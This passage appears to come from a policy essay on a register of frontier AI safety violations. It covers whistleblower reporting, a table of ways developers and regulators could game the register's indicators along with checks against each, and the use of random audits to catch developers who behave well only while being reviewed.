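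People who report problems may also need protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a NASA system that collects confidential aviation safety reports, and a federal platform where researchers can report software vulnerabilities to government agencies. An AI register could accept similar reports as leads and create an entry only after someone had confirmed a violation. It could also link to public incident databases, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that two of the main ones use different data fields, so someone would have to make the links by hand.

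### How developers and regulators could game the register

Both sides would have reasons to improve their numbers without improving safety.

| Who | Tactic | Effect on the indicators | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rename a model so that it seems to have no predecessor | Fewer successor repeats | Match by failure and safeguard, whatever the name |
| Developer | Train a safeguard on the known test | Fewer failed retests | Keep some questions secret |
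| Developer | Replace precise promises with vague ones | Fewer violations | Archive every version of the safety framework |
| Regulator | Combine ten violations into one finding | Higher penalty ratio | Recount violations in a sample of case files |
| Regulator | Close an old finding and issue a new one for the same problem | Shorter time to close | Link the entries and add their durations |
| Regulator | Downgrade a finding to an informal observation | Fewer open findings and repeats | Keep the entry and record the change |

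The OCC's new rules show why the last check matters. A weakness that becomes a "supervisory observation" can disappear from the record even though the bank still has it. The OCC can also end an enforcement action once a bank is in "substantial compliance", even if the bank has not met some minor requirements. That may be a sensible use of staff, but an AI register should code such a case differently from a complete repair.

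Developers can also behave well only while auditors are watching. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* calls this "review-time behavior" and suggests timing reviews to coincide with risky events such as a model's release, when good behavior is most useful. Unannounced random audits would show whether the good behavior lasts. An outside auditor should also retest a random sample of repairs that the regulator has already accepted. Accepting a repair that didn't fix the problem improves the record of both the developer and the regulator, so neither has much reason to look for such mistakes.
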